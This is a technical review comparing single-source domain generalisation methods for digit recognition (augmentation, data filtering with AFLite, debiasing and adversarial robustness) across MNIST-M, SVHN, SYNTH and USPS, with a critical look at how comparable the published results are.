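The search makes almost no difference on inverted digits, where accuracy is 99.2% with it and 99.1% with random triples, but it helps on MNIST-M and SVHN. Averaged over the four shifted sets, random edits add about eight points to standard training, and using the search to choose harmful edits adds another four.

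The SVHN row also suggests that learning to read inverted digits helps a network little on SVHN. RDA reads inverted digits almost perfectly but still misreads six street numbers in ten. This is hard to reconcile with the 54.2% that Tian and colleagues reached on SVHN by adding only reversed copies. Volpi and Murino trained on the whole MNIST training set for a million steps, a hundred times as many as Qiao and colleagues. Such long training may overfit the network to the listed edits, but nobody has tested this.

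Two general-purpose methods also use ordinary edits such as rotation, shearing, contrast changes and solarising. AutoAugment searches for the combination of edits, strengths and probabilities that works best on a given dataset. RandAugment skips the search and applies a few randomly chosen edits at one common strength. Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization*, tested both on the digit sets and found average accuracies of 62.7% for AutoAugment and 66.4% for RandAugment. RandAugment is ahead mainly because of MNIST-M, where it scores 74.1% and AutoAugment scores 60.5%. AutoAugment was designed to raise accuracy on ordinary test images, and the edits that do this may not be the ones that help on shifted images.

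*AdvST* combines ordinary edits with ADA's gradient steps. For each digit, the program picks a chain of one to three edits from a set of twelve, which includes rotation and translation. Most of the edits have adjustable strengths, written $\omega$, and twenty gradient steps change these strengths to make the digit harder:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \beta\,\nabla_\omega\Big[\ell(\theta;\tau(x;\omega),y) - \lambda\,\|v'-v\|^2\Big]$$

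Here $\tau(x;\omega)$ is the edited digit, $v$ and $v'$ are the network's features for the original and edited digits, and $\beta$ is the step size. Each strength affects the whole image, so *AdvST* can move or rotate the entire digit.

The edits raised the average accuracy over the four shifted sets from 59.3% to 77.0%. Adding two terms to the loss raised it to 80.0%. One term pulls together the features of images of the same digit, and the other concerns the entropy of the network's outputs.

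The experiment has no control that applies the same edits at random strengths. In Volpi and Murino's comparison, random edits alone produced about two thirds of the total gain.

### Networks that generate new looks

Another group of methods trains a second network to alter the digits. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization*, start from random filters and add a trainable part. Their method, L2D, sends each digit through several branches. Each branch applies a convolution with newly drawn random weights, then a trainable adjustment, then a second random convolution that restores the original image size. A random weighted sum of the branches gives the new image. The adjustment in branch $k$ is

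$$T(f) = \sigma_k\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu_k,$$

where $f$ is the output of the first convolution and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are its mean and spread. The trainable values $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ can differ from one position to the next. L2D can therefore put an uneven pattern behind a digit, which RandConv cannot do with an even background.

Training alternates between the generator and the classifier. The generator learns to make the features of the new image hard to predict from those of the original, by lowering an estimate of their mutual information. Another loss term keeps the average features of each digit class close to the originals, so that a 3 remains a 3. The classifier then trains on both the original and new images, with an extra loss that draws together the features of images of the same digit.

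L2D averages 74.5%, compared with 72.9% for RandConv and 74.6% for RandConv with ordinary augmentation. On digits, L2D's trainable generator therefore shows no advantage over random filters with ordinary augmentation. Wang and colleagues tested L2D's parts separately on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The average there fell from 55.2% to 53.5% without the trainable adjustments, and to 45.4% without any generated images.

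Li and colleagues' method, PDEN, trains up to twenty generators one after another instead of using random filters, and trains the classifier again after each one. Each generator is an autoencoder that encodes a digit, uses random numbers to rescale and shift the encoded features, and decodes the result into a new image.

Four terms in the loss guide the generator:

- The classifier should still read the new image correctly.
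- Another network should be able to rebuild the original digit from the new one.
- The classifier's features for the new image should differ from those for the original.
- Two draws of the random numbers should give visibly different images.

The third term uses a contrastive loss,

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(z\cdot z^+)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z\cdot z_j)},$$

where $z$ and $z^+$ are feature lists for a digit and its altered copy, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. The loss is low when a digit's features are closer to those of its own copy than to those of other images. The classifier lowers it and the generator raises it (through a modified formula, since the original made training unstable).

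The first two terms check that an altered digit is still readable, which ADA and M-ADA do not do. M-ADA's accuracy fell after three rounds of augmentation, whereas PDEN's rose quickly over the first few generators and then levelled off. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that PDEN's images are safer to train on. The check is imperfect because the generator and the classifier train together, so the classifier can learn to label an image as a digit that no person would see in it.

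PDEN averages 74.8%, almost the same as L2D, but it does better on SYNTH (69.4% against 63.7%) and worse on MNIST-M (82.2% against 87.3%).

Neither gains much on USPS, probably because these generators mostly change colour and texture. PDEN can also use a generator that warps the image, but Li and colleagues used the autoencoder for their digit results. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that varied images help little on USPS because its strokes are similar to MNIST's. But French and colleagues reached over 95% on USPS by shifting MNIST digits, so there was still plenty of room for improvement.

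### Does random augmentation make a network forget?

*Dealing with the Evil Twins*, from June 2025, argues that varying the edits can hurt as well as help, because training on one edit can erase what a network learned from another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

The paper demonstrates this by training a network on MNIST digits turned 45 degrees clockwise, training it again on digits at another angle, and then testing it on digits at the first angle. The table gives selected results.

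| Difference between the two angles | Accuracy on the first kind (%) | Share of weights with opposing gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.7 | 26.1 |
| 30° | 92.1 | 30.6 |
| 50° | 62.4 | 33.0 |
| 90° | 25.2 | 34.1 |

The right-hand column shows the share of weights that the two edits would change in opposite directions. This is the proposed cause, because training on one edit would then undo part of the training on the other. But the share rises by only one percentage point between 50 and 90 degrees, while accuracy drops by 37. The share is also already 26% when the angles are identical. The experiment is harsher than normal random augmentation, in which each edit keeps returning throughout training.

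The remedy is to average the network's weights with an earlier copy. At regular intervals, the program finds the 80% of weights that have changed most since the last saved copy $\theta_s$ and moves each of them halfway back:

$$\theta \leftarrow m\odot\frac{\theta+\theta_s}{2} + (1-m)\odot\theta$$

Here $m$ is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The change raised RandAugment's average from 71.8% to 78.9%, with almost no overhead. Storing altered images and training on them again, the usual protection against forgetting, reached only 73.7%.

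Averaging clearly helped, but this does not prove that forgetting was the problem, because averaging also smooths out the noise of individual training steps, which could improve accuracy by itself. Averaging every weight, without selecting any, gave 77.8% (the paper's table swaps the column headings for the digits and PACS). Forgetting also does not explain why the gain was 15 points on SYNTH but less than one on MNIST-M. RandAugment's score is five points higher here than in Li and colleagues' test, so the choice of network or settings matters about as much as many of the methods.

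*PEER pressure* (2025), published a month earlier, describes a related problem in which augmentation distorts a network's features and accuracy on the shifted sets swings up and down during training. Its method, PEER, uses two models. One trains on the augmented images, and the other accumulates what the first has learned by averaging that model's weights over time. An entropy-based term in the loss keeps their features aligned. If accuracy swings this way, a published score can depend on when training stops.

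### Adjusting the features to the kind of image

In April 2026, Heidari and colleagues reported the highest average on the four digit sets, 82.7%. They describe earlier augmentation as a lottery, in which a network does well on test sets that happen to resemble its altered images and badly on others. Their method, BiSDG, groups its image edits into five families and trains a module to adjust the network's features to each family.

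| Family | Edits |
|---|---|
| colour shift | hue, saturation and brightness; contrast; solarising |
| geometric distortion | rotation; translation; shearing |
| photometric degradation | inversion; fewer brightness levels; histogram equalisation, which evens out the spread of brightness |
| texture alteration | sharpening; contrast; cutout, which blanks out a square |
| scale and shape | scaling; rotation; cutout |

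The module takes the features of a whole batch of images and returns two lists of numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The network then standardises the features $z$ of each image with the batch's mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and rescales them:

$$\tilde z = \gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Suppose a batch consists of inverted digits and some features respond much more strongly than usual to the white background. Standardising removes the overall increase, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ can then strengthen the features that still distinguish the digits.

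Training has two levels. At the inner level, the classifier learns from ordinary MNIST digits, with a penalty if a small worst-case change to a digit alters the classifier's answer. At the outer level, the module learns to lower the classifier's loss on the five families of altered images. The altered images therefore never train the classifier directly. To update the module, the program estimates how changing it would affect the classifier's next training step. It does this with a small trial change in the weights, which takes less computation than calculating second derivatives.

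BiSDG scores 85.2% on MNIST-M, 70.1% on SVHN, 79.8% on SYNTH and 96.0% on USPS. Without the penalty for worst-case changes, the average drops to 79.2%, and without standardisation it drops to 81.2%. Heidari and colleagues did not test a plain network trained directly on the five families, so it is unknown how much the module itself contributes. *AdvST* reaches 80.1% with similar edits and no such module, which suggests that the edits account for much of the score.

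The module may also give BiSDG an advantage over the other methods. The formulas compute $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from a batch, which at test time would consist of shifted images. The network would then adjust to SVHN as a whole before classifying any single image. Single-source rules allow this because they forbid shifted images only in training, but RandConv and *AdvST* networks can classify each image on its own.

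Two papers from later in 2026, *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* and *PAPT++*, combine adversarial tuning with image generation, so researchers are turning to generative models for useful variety.

### Colour changes and shape changes help different sets

The next table gives the accuracies in per cent. MetaCNN is a 2022 method with a modified convolutional network, and its row comes from *Dealing with the Evil Twins*. MCL is a 2023 method designed to infer the causes of a shift from simulated domains, and its row comes from Heidari and colleagues.

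| Method | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 60.5 | 45.2 | 64.5 | 80.6 | 62.7 |
| RandAugment (Li and colleagues) | 74.1 | 54.8 | 59.6 | 77.3 | 66.4 |
| RSDA | 81.5 | 47.4 | 62.0 | 83.1 | 68.5 |
| RandConv, blended | 87.8 | 57.5 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 72.9 |
| L2D | 87.3 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 84.0 | 74.5 |
| PDEN | 82.2 | 62.2 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 74.8 |
| MetaCNN | **88.3** | 66.5 | 70.7 | 89.6 | 78.8 |
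| MCL | 78.3 | 69.9 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 78.8 |
| RandAugment with weight averaging | 77.8 | 63.9 | **80.5** | 93.4 | 78.9 |
| *AdvST* | 79.8 | 67.5 | 78.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
| BiSDG | 85.2 | **70.1** | 79.8 | **96.0** | **82.7** |

No method is best on every set. Heidari and colleagues report that BiSDG leads on all four sets, but their table leaves out RandConv, L2D and MetaCNN, which all do better than BiSDG on MNIST-M.

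Gains in percentage points favour SVHN, where standard training makes the most errors. The share of standard training's errors that a method removes is a fairer measure. The figures for RandConv and RSDA use the baselines from their own papers, and the other figures use the 2020 baseline of Qiao and colleagues, which later papers repeat.

| Errors removed (%) | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
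| RSDA | 55 | 17 | 27 | 10 |
| RandConv, blended | 70 | 36 | 36 | 20 |
| L2D | 73 | 49 | 40 | 30 |
| PDEN | 62 | 48 | 49 | 36 |
| RandAugment with weight averaging | 53 | 50 | 68 | 71 |
| *AdvST* | 57 | 55 | 64 | 77 |
| BiSDG | 69 | 59 | 67 | 83 |

The first four methods mainly change colour, contrast and texture, and they help most on MNIST-M and least on USPS. The last three also rotate and move the digits, and they help most on USPS. This fits how the sets differ from MNIST. MNIST-M differs in colours and background, USPS mainly in size and position, and SYNTH in both respects.

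Li and colleagues' result for RandAugment does not fit, because the method includes geometric edits but raised accuracy on USPS by less than half a point. The version in *Dealing with the Evil Twins* scored 87.1% on USPS even before weight averaging. Different edit strengths could explain the gap, since turning or moving a digit too far produces images unlike any in USPS.

RandConv and L2D may do so well on MNIST-M because random filters reverse each colour channel separately. Inversion, solarising and contrast changes treat the three identical channels of an MNIST digit alike, so a grey digit stays grey. But BiSDG reaches 85.2% using mostly these edits, so changing the channels separately cannot be essential.

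*AdvST* offers a more general explanation for the trade-off between MNIST-M and SYNTH. Networks trained on either dataset do poorly on the other, so a method that prepares a network for one won't necessarily prepare it for the other. BiSDG scores highly on both, so the trade-off is not strict.

SVHN benefits from both kinds of change. Shifting and stretching alone hardly helped on SVHN in French and colleagues' experiments, but AdvST and BiSDG combine such edits with intensity changes and score four to eight points higher than L2D and PDEN. Even so, BiSDG remains 22 points below a network trained on SVHN itself. None of the edits listed for these methods adds a second digit beside the first or a photograph behind it.

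## How do augmentation, debiasing, extra data and data filtering compare?

The methods that do well on the shifted sets all train on altered digits. The alternatives are to add real images from another source, change the training objective, or remove training images that seem too easy. Gokhale and colleagues compared one method of each kind under the MNIST-10k protocol. The best was again a method that alters the images, although they class it as debiasing. Removing images clearly made performance worse.

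### Five strategies on the same digits

All figures are accuracies in per cent. The average leaves out USPS because one of the networks trains on it.

| Strategy | Data or method | MNIST | MNIST-M | SVHN | SYNTH | Average of shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | MNIST | 98.40 | 58.09 | 33.85 | 45.94 | 45.96 |
| Extra data | MNIST and USPS | 98.54 | 59.79 | 33.87 | 48.42 | 47.36 |
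| Augmentation | M-ADA | 99.30 | 67.94 | 42.55 | 48.95 | 53.15 |
| Debiasing | RandConv | 98.86 | 87.67 | 54.95 | 63.37 | 68.66 |
| Filtering | AFLite | 95.27 | 51.04 | 22.07 | 27.83 | 33.65 |

M-ADA adds digits altered by gradient steps, and RandConv passes digits through random filters. AFLite removes the training examples that a simple classifier most easily gets right.

Adding USPS raises the average by 1.4 points and leaves accuracy on SVHN unchanged. The gain could be chance, since standard training varies by several points between runs on these sets. USPS digits are light on dark like MNIST's, so they don't expose the network to reversed contrast, colour or clutter. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that more data helps on shifted sets, but on digits the content of the extra data seems to matter more than the amount. The coloured training sets in Digits-DG, for example, roughly double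 accuracy on SVHN.

Filtering lowers the average by 12 points. On SVHN, the classifier trained on filtered data scores only 2.5 points higher than a program that always answers "1". Filtering also nearly triples the error rate on ordinary MNIST digits, from 1.6% to 4.7%.

Gokhale and colleagues ran the same five strategies on two language tasks. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In question answering, it searches a passage for the answer to a question. The table gives average accuracy on shifted test sets, in per cent.

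| Strategy | Language inference | Question answering | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.74 | 32.91 | 45.96 |
| Extra data | 63.30 | 42.69 | 47.36 |
| Augmentation | 63.14 | 32.35 | 53.15 |
| Debiasing | 63.37 | 34.34 | 68.66 |
| Filtering | 65.75 | 21.38 | 33.65 |

Filtering is the best strategy for language inference and the worst for the other two tasks. Extra data brings its largest gain in question answering, where it consists of five more question datasets. The methods used for each strategy also differ between tasks. In question answering, for example, filtering keeps the 10% of questions that a model answers worst when it sees only the passage.

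### Where the digit figures come from

The M-ADA row matches the figures that Qiao and colleagues published, to two decimals. The RandConv row, including the 98.86% on MNIST, matches a row in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*. Gokhale and colleagues almost certainly copied it from that paper, because the figures are averages over five runs with standard deviations of up to 1.9 points, and a new experiment would be unlikely to produce the same decimals. They could have copied the M-ADA row too, or they could have tested the trained networks that Qiao and colleagues released.

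The standard-training row matches neither source on the shifted sets, so it is probably a new measurement. The table therefore compares each method with a baseline from a different experiment, which affects M-ADA most. M-ADA gains 13.1 points over Qiao and colleagues' own baseline, which averages 40.1% on the three coloured sets, but only 7.2 points over the baseline in the table. RandConv's gain changes little, from 23.8 points over its own baseline to 22.7 over the table's.

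A bigger problem is that papers categorise the same method differently. The random-convolutions paper presents RandConv as data augmentation, while Gokhale and colleagues class it as debiasing because it penalises different predictions for differently filtered versions of the same digit. But that penalty accounts for less than one point of RandConv's 24-point gain. Nearly all the rest comes from training on the filtered images.

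If RandConv counts as augmentation, the digit comparison includes two augmentation methods, which score 15 points apart, and no debiasing method. The comparison then shows that one kind of altered image is much more useful than another, but it provides no evidence that debiasing beats augmentation.

### How AFLite chooses what to remove

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a large collection of commonsense puzzles and AFLite, a data filter that needs less compute than an earlier version, which retrained a large model in every round. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) added a theory of the method and tested it on sentences and photographs. It assumes that examples a simple classifier always gets right often contain an accidental clue to the label.

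The ideal filter would find the subset $S$ of the dataset $D$, with at least $n$ examples, that is hardest to predict:

$$\min_{S\subset D,\;|S|\ge n} \mathcal{R}(\Phi,S,\mathcal{M})$$

Here $\Phi$ is a fixed way of turning examples into features, $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of simple classifiers, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the accuracy those classifiers reach on held-out examples from $S$. There are far too many subsets to try, so AFLite removes examples in batches:

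1. It trains a network on a small random part of the data, then sets that part aside. The network converts every remaining example into features.
2. It splits the remaining examples at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part, fits a linear classifier to the first and predicts the labels of the second. For SNLI, a set of 550,000 sentence pairs, Le Bras and colleagues repeated this 64 times per round, with 50,000 training examples each time.
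3. It gives each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were right:

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{correct held-out predictions for } i}{\text{all held-out predictions for } i}$$

4. It removes the examples with the highest scores, up to a set number per round (10,000 for SNLI), as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 on what is left, and stops when the dataset reaches its target size or too few examples pass the threshold.

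Suppose a neatly written 7 is in the held-out part 40 times and the linear classifier labels it correctly 39 times. Its score is 0.975, so it is a candidate for removal. The classifier might correctly label a 7 that looks like a 1 only 25 times out of 40, so that image would score 0.625 and stay in the dataset.

A linear classifier on a trained network's features labels almost every MNIST digit correctly, so most digits would score close to 1 and the threshold would keep few of them from being removed. Filtering probably stops when the dataset reaches its target size, and the remaining digits are the hard-to-read ones.

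### How many examples did the filter leave?

Gokhale and colleagues do not report how many images they used for the filtering row. In their analysis, they mention removing 90% of the MNIST data, which would leave 1,000 images, or about 100 per digit. The classes may also be uneven, because AFLite doesn't balance them. In SNLI, it kept many more neutral pairs than contradictions. On MNIST, it might remove more 1s than 8s, which would hurt performance on SVHN, where 1 is the most common digit.

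They say that they kept 10% of SNLI, but their results suggest that they kept a third. Nine of their ten shifted-test figures for the filtered model match those that Le Bras and colleagues reported for a filtered set of 182,000 pairs, which is a third of SNLI. The tenth is 68.9 instead of 69.9, which looks like a copying error.

Their table also lists the filtered model's accuracy on ordinary SNLI questions as 62.6%, compared with 89.6% for standard training. Le Bras and colleagues report the same 62.6% for a stricter version with 92,000 pairs, tested on questions that had also been filtered. People scored 77.8% on those questions instead of 88.1%, so some of the apparent 27-point drop may come from a harder test.

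The amount of data kept probably explains why filtering succeeded on language inference and failed on digits. Filtering kept a third of a very large dataset for language inference, but a tenth of a small one for digits.

### Filtered and random subsets of equal size

A filtered set is smaller than the original, so a fair test compares it with a random subset of the same size. Gokhale and colleagues did this on MNIST with ten sizes, from 10% to 100% of the 10,000 images. Accuracy on the shifted sets rose with the number of images for both kinds of subset, and random subsets did better than those filtered by AFLite. The smaller size therefore explains only part of the drop in accuracy, because AFLite also selects worse images than random sampling does.

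Le Bras and colleagues found the opposite on sentences and photographs. The table gives their accuracies in per cent. HANS tests whether language inference models rely on shortcuts such as word overlap, and each of its three rows covers a different shortcut. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Test | All training data | Random subset | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
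| HANS, shared words | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| HANS, shared word sequence | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| HANS, shared phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 20.6 | 8.5 | 10.4 |

On HANS, training on the third of the data that AFLite selects gives better results than training on all of it. Results on this test vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points for the filtered subset in the third row, but the filtered subset does better in all three rows. On ImageNet-A, training on a filtered 40% of the photographs beats training on a random 40% by two points, but both are far worse than training on the full set.

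In Gokhale and colleagues' language results, the benefit of filtering also comes almost entirely from the three HANS tests. Filtering raises the total across all ten tests by about 40 points, but the gains and losses on the other seven roughly cancel out.

### Why filtering needs counterexamples

SNLI's sentence pairs contain clues to the answer. A model that reads only the second sentence of each pair still gets 72.0% right, about twice the rate expected from guessing among three answers. After strict filtering with AFLite, this falls to 48.5%. Word overlap between the two sentences is another clue. AFLite removed a pair in which a man smiles behind a food stand and the second sentence says only that a man smiles, which follows from the first and repeats its words. It kept a pair whose sentences share words but contradict each other. In the first, a player kicks a ball towards the goal,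 and in the second, a player passes the ball in a soccer game.

SNLI already contains examples in which overlap points to the wrong answer. Removing easy pairs makes these counterexamples a larger share of the training data, so a model that relies on overlap makes more training errors.

MNIST has no such examples for its black background, and neither does any subset of it. The same limit applies to methods that give examples different weights instead of removing them. REPAIR, for instance, gives biased examples less weight, and other methods give more weight to examples with a high loss. All of them minimise a weighted loss,

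$$L_w(f) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i), \qquad w_i \ge 0,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of image $i$. Filtering sets some weights to zero. Two classifiers that agree on every MNIST digit but differ on inverted ones have the same weighted loss for any choice of weights, just as they have the same ordinary loss. No filter or reweighting scheme can make the training loss favour the one that reads both polarities.

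Reweighting could, however, correct a colour bias in an altered MNIST, provided each digit appeared in both colours. For example, if 900 of 1,000 images of a 3 were green and 100 were red, giving each red image nine times the weight of a green one would make the two colours count equally.

Filtering can still have an effect, because different weights can lead training to a different classifier among those that fit the data. On digits, the result was worse. One likely reason is that the filter removed clear examples of each shape. Most MNIST-M digits have the same ordinary shapes as MNIST's, and a network trained mainly on odd or ambiguous digits has fewer examples of those shapes to learn from. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can remove examples that are easy for good reasons.

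Handwriting varies within MNIST, so data filtering could in principle help with unusual slants or stroke widths. USPS would be the natural test of that, but Gokhale and colleagues report no USPS result for the filtered network.

They also illustrate filtering with an artificial dataset of 10,000 points, in which one class forms an inner ring and the other an outer ring. A fifth of the points sit in two extra clusters, one on the right for the first class and one on the left for the second, which makes horizontal position a misleading clue to the class. AFLite removed both clusters, as intended, yet accuracy on points without the clue fell. This is weak evidence against filtering because the classifier was linear. A straight line cannot separate an inner ring from an outer one, so the classifier had little to use except the clue. In a similar experiment by Le Bras and colleagues, filtering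 cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, while the accuracy of a classifier that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

### Debiasing that leaves the images alone

Debiasing can avoid the limit on weighted losses by adding a term that depends on how the network reaches its answer. The developer has to decide in advance which cues the network should not use. In HEX and PAR, two methods from 2019, those cues are texture and other local patterns.

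*Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) built HEX around the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, an old measure of texture. The matrix counts how often a pixel of one brightness has a neighbour of another brightness in a given direction. With brightness reduced to 16 levels, the matrix is 16 by 16. It records how rough or smooth an image is and almost nothing about where the strokes are.

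A test of this used a mixture of MNIST, SVHN, MNIST-M and USPS. Features from a trainable version of the matrix identified an image's source dataset 73.8% of the time but its digit only 16.1% of the time. Features from an ordinary network layer identified the source dataset 68.6% of the time and the digit 44.7% of the time.

HEX runs a texture branch of this kind beside the normal network. For a batch of images, let $F_A$ be the scores computed from both branches together and $F_G$ the scores from texture alone, with one row per image and one column per label. Training uses

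$$F_L = \left(I - F_G(F_G^\top F_G)^{-1}F_G^\top\right)F_A,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This is the remainder after a linear regression of $F_A$ on $F_G$, or the part of the scores that texture cannot explain. The network has to lower its loss with that part. At test time, HEX switches the texture branch off.

Wang and colleagues tested HEX mainly on training data whose superficial features vary. In one experiment, they put cartoon faces with seven expressions on seven backgrounds and varied how strongly expression and background were correlated in training. HEX's performance stayed fairly stable as the correlation increased, while most other methods got worse. In another, they gave MNIST digits two surface patterns in training and a third in testing. HEX had a clear advantage in the hardest version, where the digits 0 to 4 had one training pattern and 5 to 9 had the other.

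Plain MNIST has only one texture, so the texture branch has no misleading pattern to find. The co-occurrence matrix lets it learn roughly how much ink and edge a digit has, and this information helps identify the digit. Wang and colleagues report that HEX slightly lowers accuracy on standard MNIST because it removes some of this useful information along with the texture.

PAR comes from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It adds a small side classifier to an early layer, which tries to name the digit from the features at a single position, and so from a patch a few pixels wide. The same side classifier works at every position. Training improves it, and at the same time changes the early layer to make it fail:

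$$\min_{\delta,\theta}\; \ell\big(f(g(x;\delta);\theta),y\big) - \frac{\lambda}{m'n'}\sum_{i,j}\ell\big(h(g(x;\delta)_{i,j};\phi),y\big)$$

Here $g$ is the early layer with weights $\delta$, $f$ is the rest of the network with weights $\theta$, and $h$ is the side classifier with weights $\phi$. The early layer produces an $m'$ by $n'$ grid of features, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the label can't be predicted from any single patch, the network has to combine patches, which should make it rely more on overall shape.

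The random-convolutions paper tested PAR under the MNIST-10k protocol. PAR averaged 55.67% accuracy over all four shifted sets, including USPS, compared with 53.50% for standard training. The standard-training average had a standard deviation of 4.2 points over five runs, so the gain could be due to chance. In the same experiment, simple colour jitter averaged 56.98%, and the RandConv variant in Gokhale and colleagues' table averaged 72.02%.

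This compares debiasing with augmentation better than Gokhale and colleagues' table does, because PAR doesn't alter the images. The comparison may slightly understate PAR's performance, since a rival team implemented it. On PACS, that implementation gained only 0.1 points over its baseline, while Wang and colleagues reported a gain of about four.

PAR is also unlikely to help much on MNIST, because a patch a few pixels wide usually contains blank background or a short piece of stroke, which is little use for identifying the digit even without the penalty. The penalty also doesn't train the network to handle strokes that are darker than their background. Colour photographs contain more local information, but reversed contrast still lowers accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a standard network scored about 92% on ordinary images and 62.8% on negatives.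 PAR raised accuracy on negatives to 66.2%, and its best variant reached 67.6%.

Qu, Pan and colleagues, in *Modality-Agnostic Debiasing for Single Domain Generalization*, offer a design that could separate debiasing from augmentation. Their method, MAD, gives a network two classifiers that share the same features. One has several heads and trains first, on the theory that standard training finds superficial cues quickly. The other then learns under a penalty for using the same directions in feature space:

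$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|W_{\text{bias}}[k]\;W_{\text{gen}}[k]^\top\right\|^2$$

$K$ is the number of labels, and $W_{\text{bias}}[k]$ and $W_{\text{gen}}[k]$ are the two classifiers' weights for label $k$. Only the second classifier is used at test time. MAD can be added to standard training or to any augmentation method, so an experiment could measure the effects of MAD and augmentation separately and together. Adding it to the augmentation method DSU raised accuracy on three-dimensional point clouds from 33.63% to 36.45%. Qu and colleagues also tested MAD on photographs and drawings, but not on digits.

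On MNIST, MAD could push the second classifier towards cues that the first ignores, but the training images cannot show which of those cues will work on street numbers.

### Adversarial attacks on the same networks

Gokhale and colleagues also measured adversarial robustness, which is accuracy on test images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause errors. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the change

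$$\delta^*_x = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\epsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),y),$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. They measured size in two ways. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value.

The tests used five attacks under each of two norms. FGSM takes one step along the gradient of the loss, while BIM and PGD take many smaller steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, and AUN adds random noise without using the network. The result for each attack is the mean accuracy over 20 values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 2.

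That range suits the $\ell_2$ norm better than the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, an $\ell_2$ limit of 2 allows a change of about 0.036 to each of the 3,072 values in an image. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn any image a uniform grey, which erases the digit. Three quarters of the $\ell_\infty$ range lies above that limit, so averages over the range partly measure accuracy on images that nobody could read.

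The network trained on filtered data did worse than the one with standard training under all ten attacks. M-ADA was the most robust method overall, which is expected because its training images are made with the same kind of gradient steps that most of the attacks use.

The paper is inconsistent about RandConv. Its results section describes both M-ADA and RandConv as more robust than standard training on digits, but its later analysis lists only language inference and question answering as tasks where debiasing improved robustness. The random-convolutions paper doesn't resolve this, because it leaves adversarial robustness to future work.

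Gokhale and colleagues then asked whether accuracy on shifted sets and adversarial robustness rise together. They calculated the correlation between the two measures for each attack, using the networks trained on 10% to 100% of MNIST. The correlation was positive for both random and filtered subsets. It was higher for random subsets under $\ell_2$ attacks and for filtered subsets under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

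Each correlation comes from about ten networks that differ mainly in how many images they trained on. More training images can improve both measures without one affecting the other. The pattern also does not hold across methods, since RandConv has by far the highest accuracy on the shifted sets but M-ADA is the most robust. In natural language inference, filtering raised average accuracy on shifted tests by four points but lowered accuracy on slightly edited sentences from 79.65% to 64.25%, although those two results may come from models trained on filtered sets of different sizes.

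## Can the published numbers be compared?

Large gaps between methods on the shifted sets are reliable. One team measured RandConv's lead of almost 20 points over standard training by running both methods on the same network, and that lead is larger than any likely error. Gaps of one or two points, which separate many of the leading methods, are much less reliable because the papers differ in how they choose settings, how many runs they average, which sets they include, which networks they train and where they get their comparison figures.

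### Choosing settings by looking at the test

Every method has settings to choose, and accuracy on MNIST is almost useless for choosing them. In *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, a network trained on greyscale digits scores 98.82% on MNIST and one trained with RandConv scores 98.85%, but their averages on the shifted sets are 55.0% and 72.9%. Researchers are therefore strongly tempted to check the shifted sets when choosing settings, although the rules forbid it.

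Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing settings is part of the learning problem, and that a method is incomplete without a stated way to choose them. They allow results selected using the test domain only if the paper labels them as such and limits access to the test data. In their own experiments, they limited each method to twenty combinations of settings and did not choose among checkpoints (versions of a network saved during training).

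Their results on Colored MNIST show how much the choice can matter. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain, scored 51.8% with settings chosen on the training domains and 70.2% with settings chosen on the test domain. Standard training scored 52.0% and 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation shows no gain over standard training when both use the training domains to choose settings, but comparing its 70.2% with standard training's 52.0% would suggest a gain of 18 points.

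The random-convolutions paper used the shifted sets to choose its settings. For example, the team left 50% of the training images unfiltered because that gave the best average over the four shifted sets. The table shows the results for 1 by 1 filters, in per cent.

| Share of original images | Average of shifted sets | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 69.19 | 98.68 |
| 70 | 69.94 | 98.64 |
| 50 | 70.63 | 98.72 |
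| 30 | 70.09 | 98.71 |
| 10 | 69.83 | 98.66 |
| 0 | 69.32 | 98.55 |

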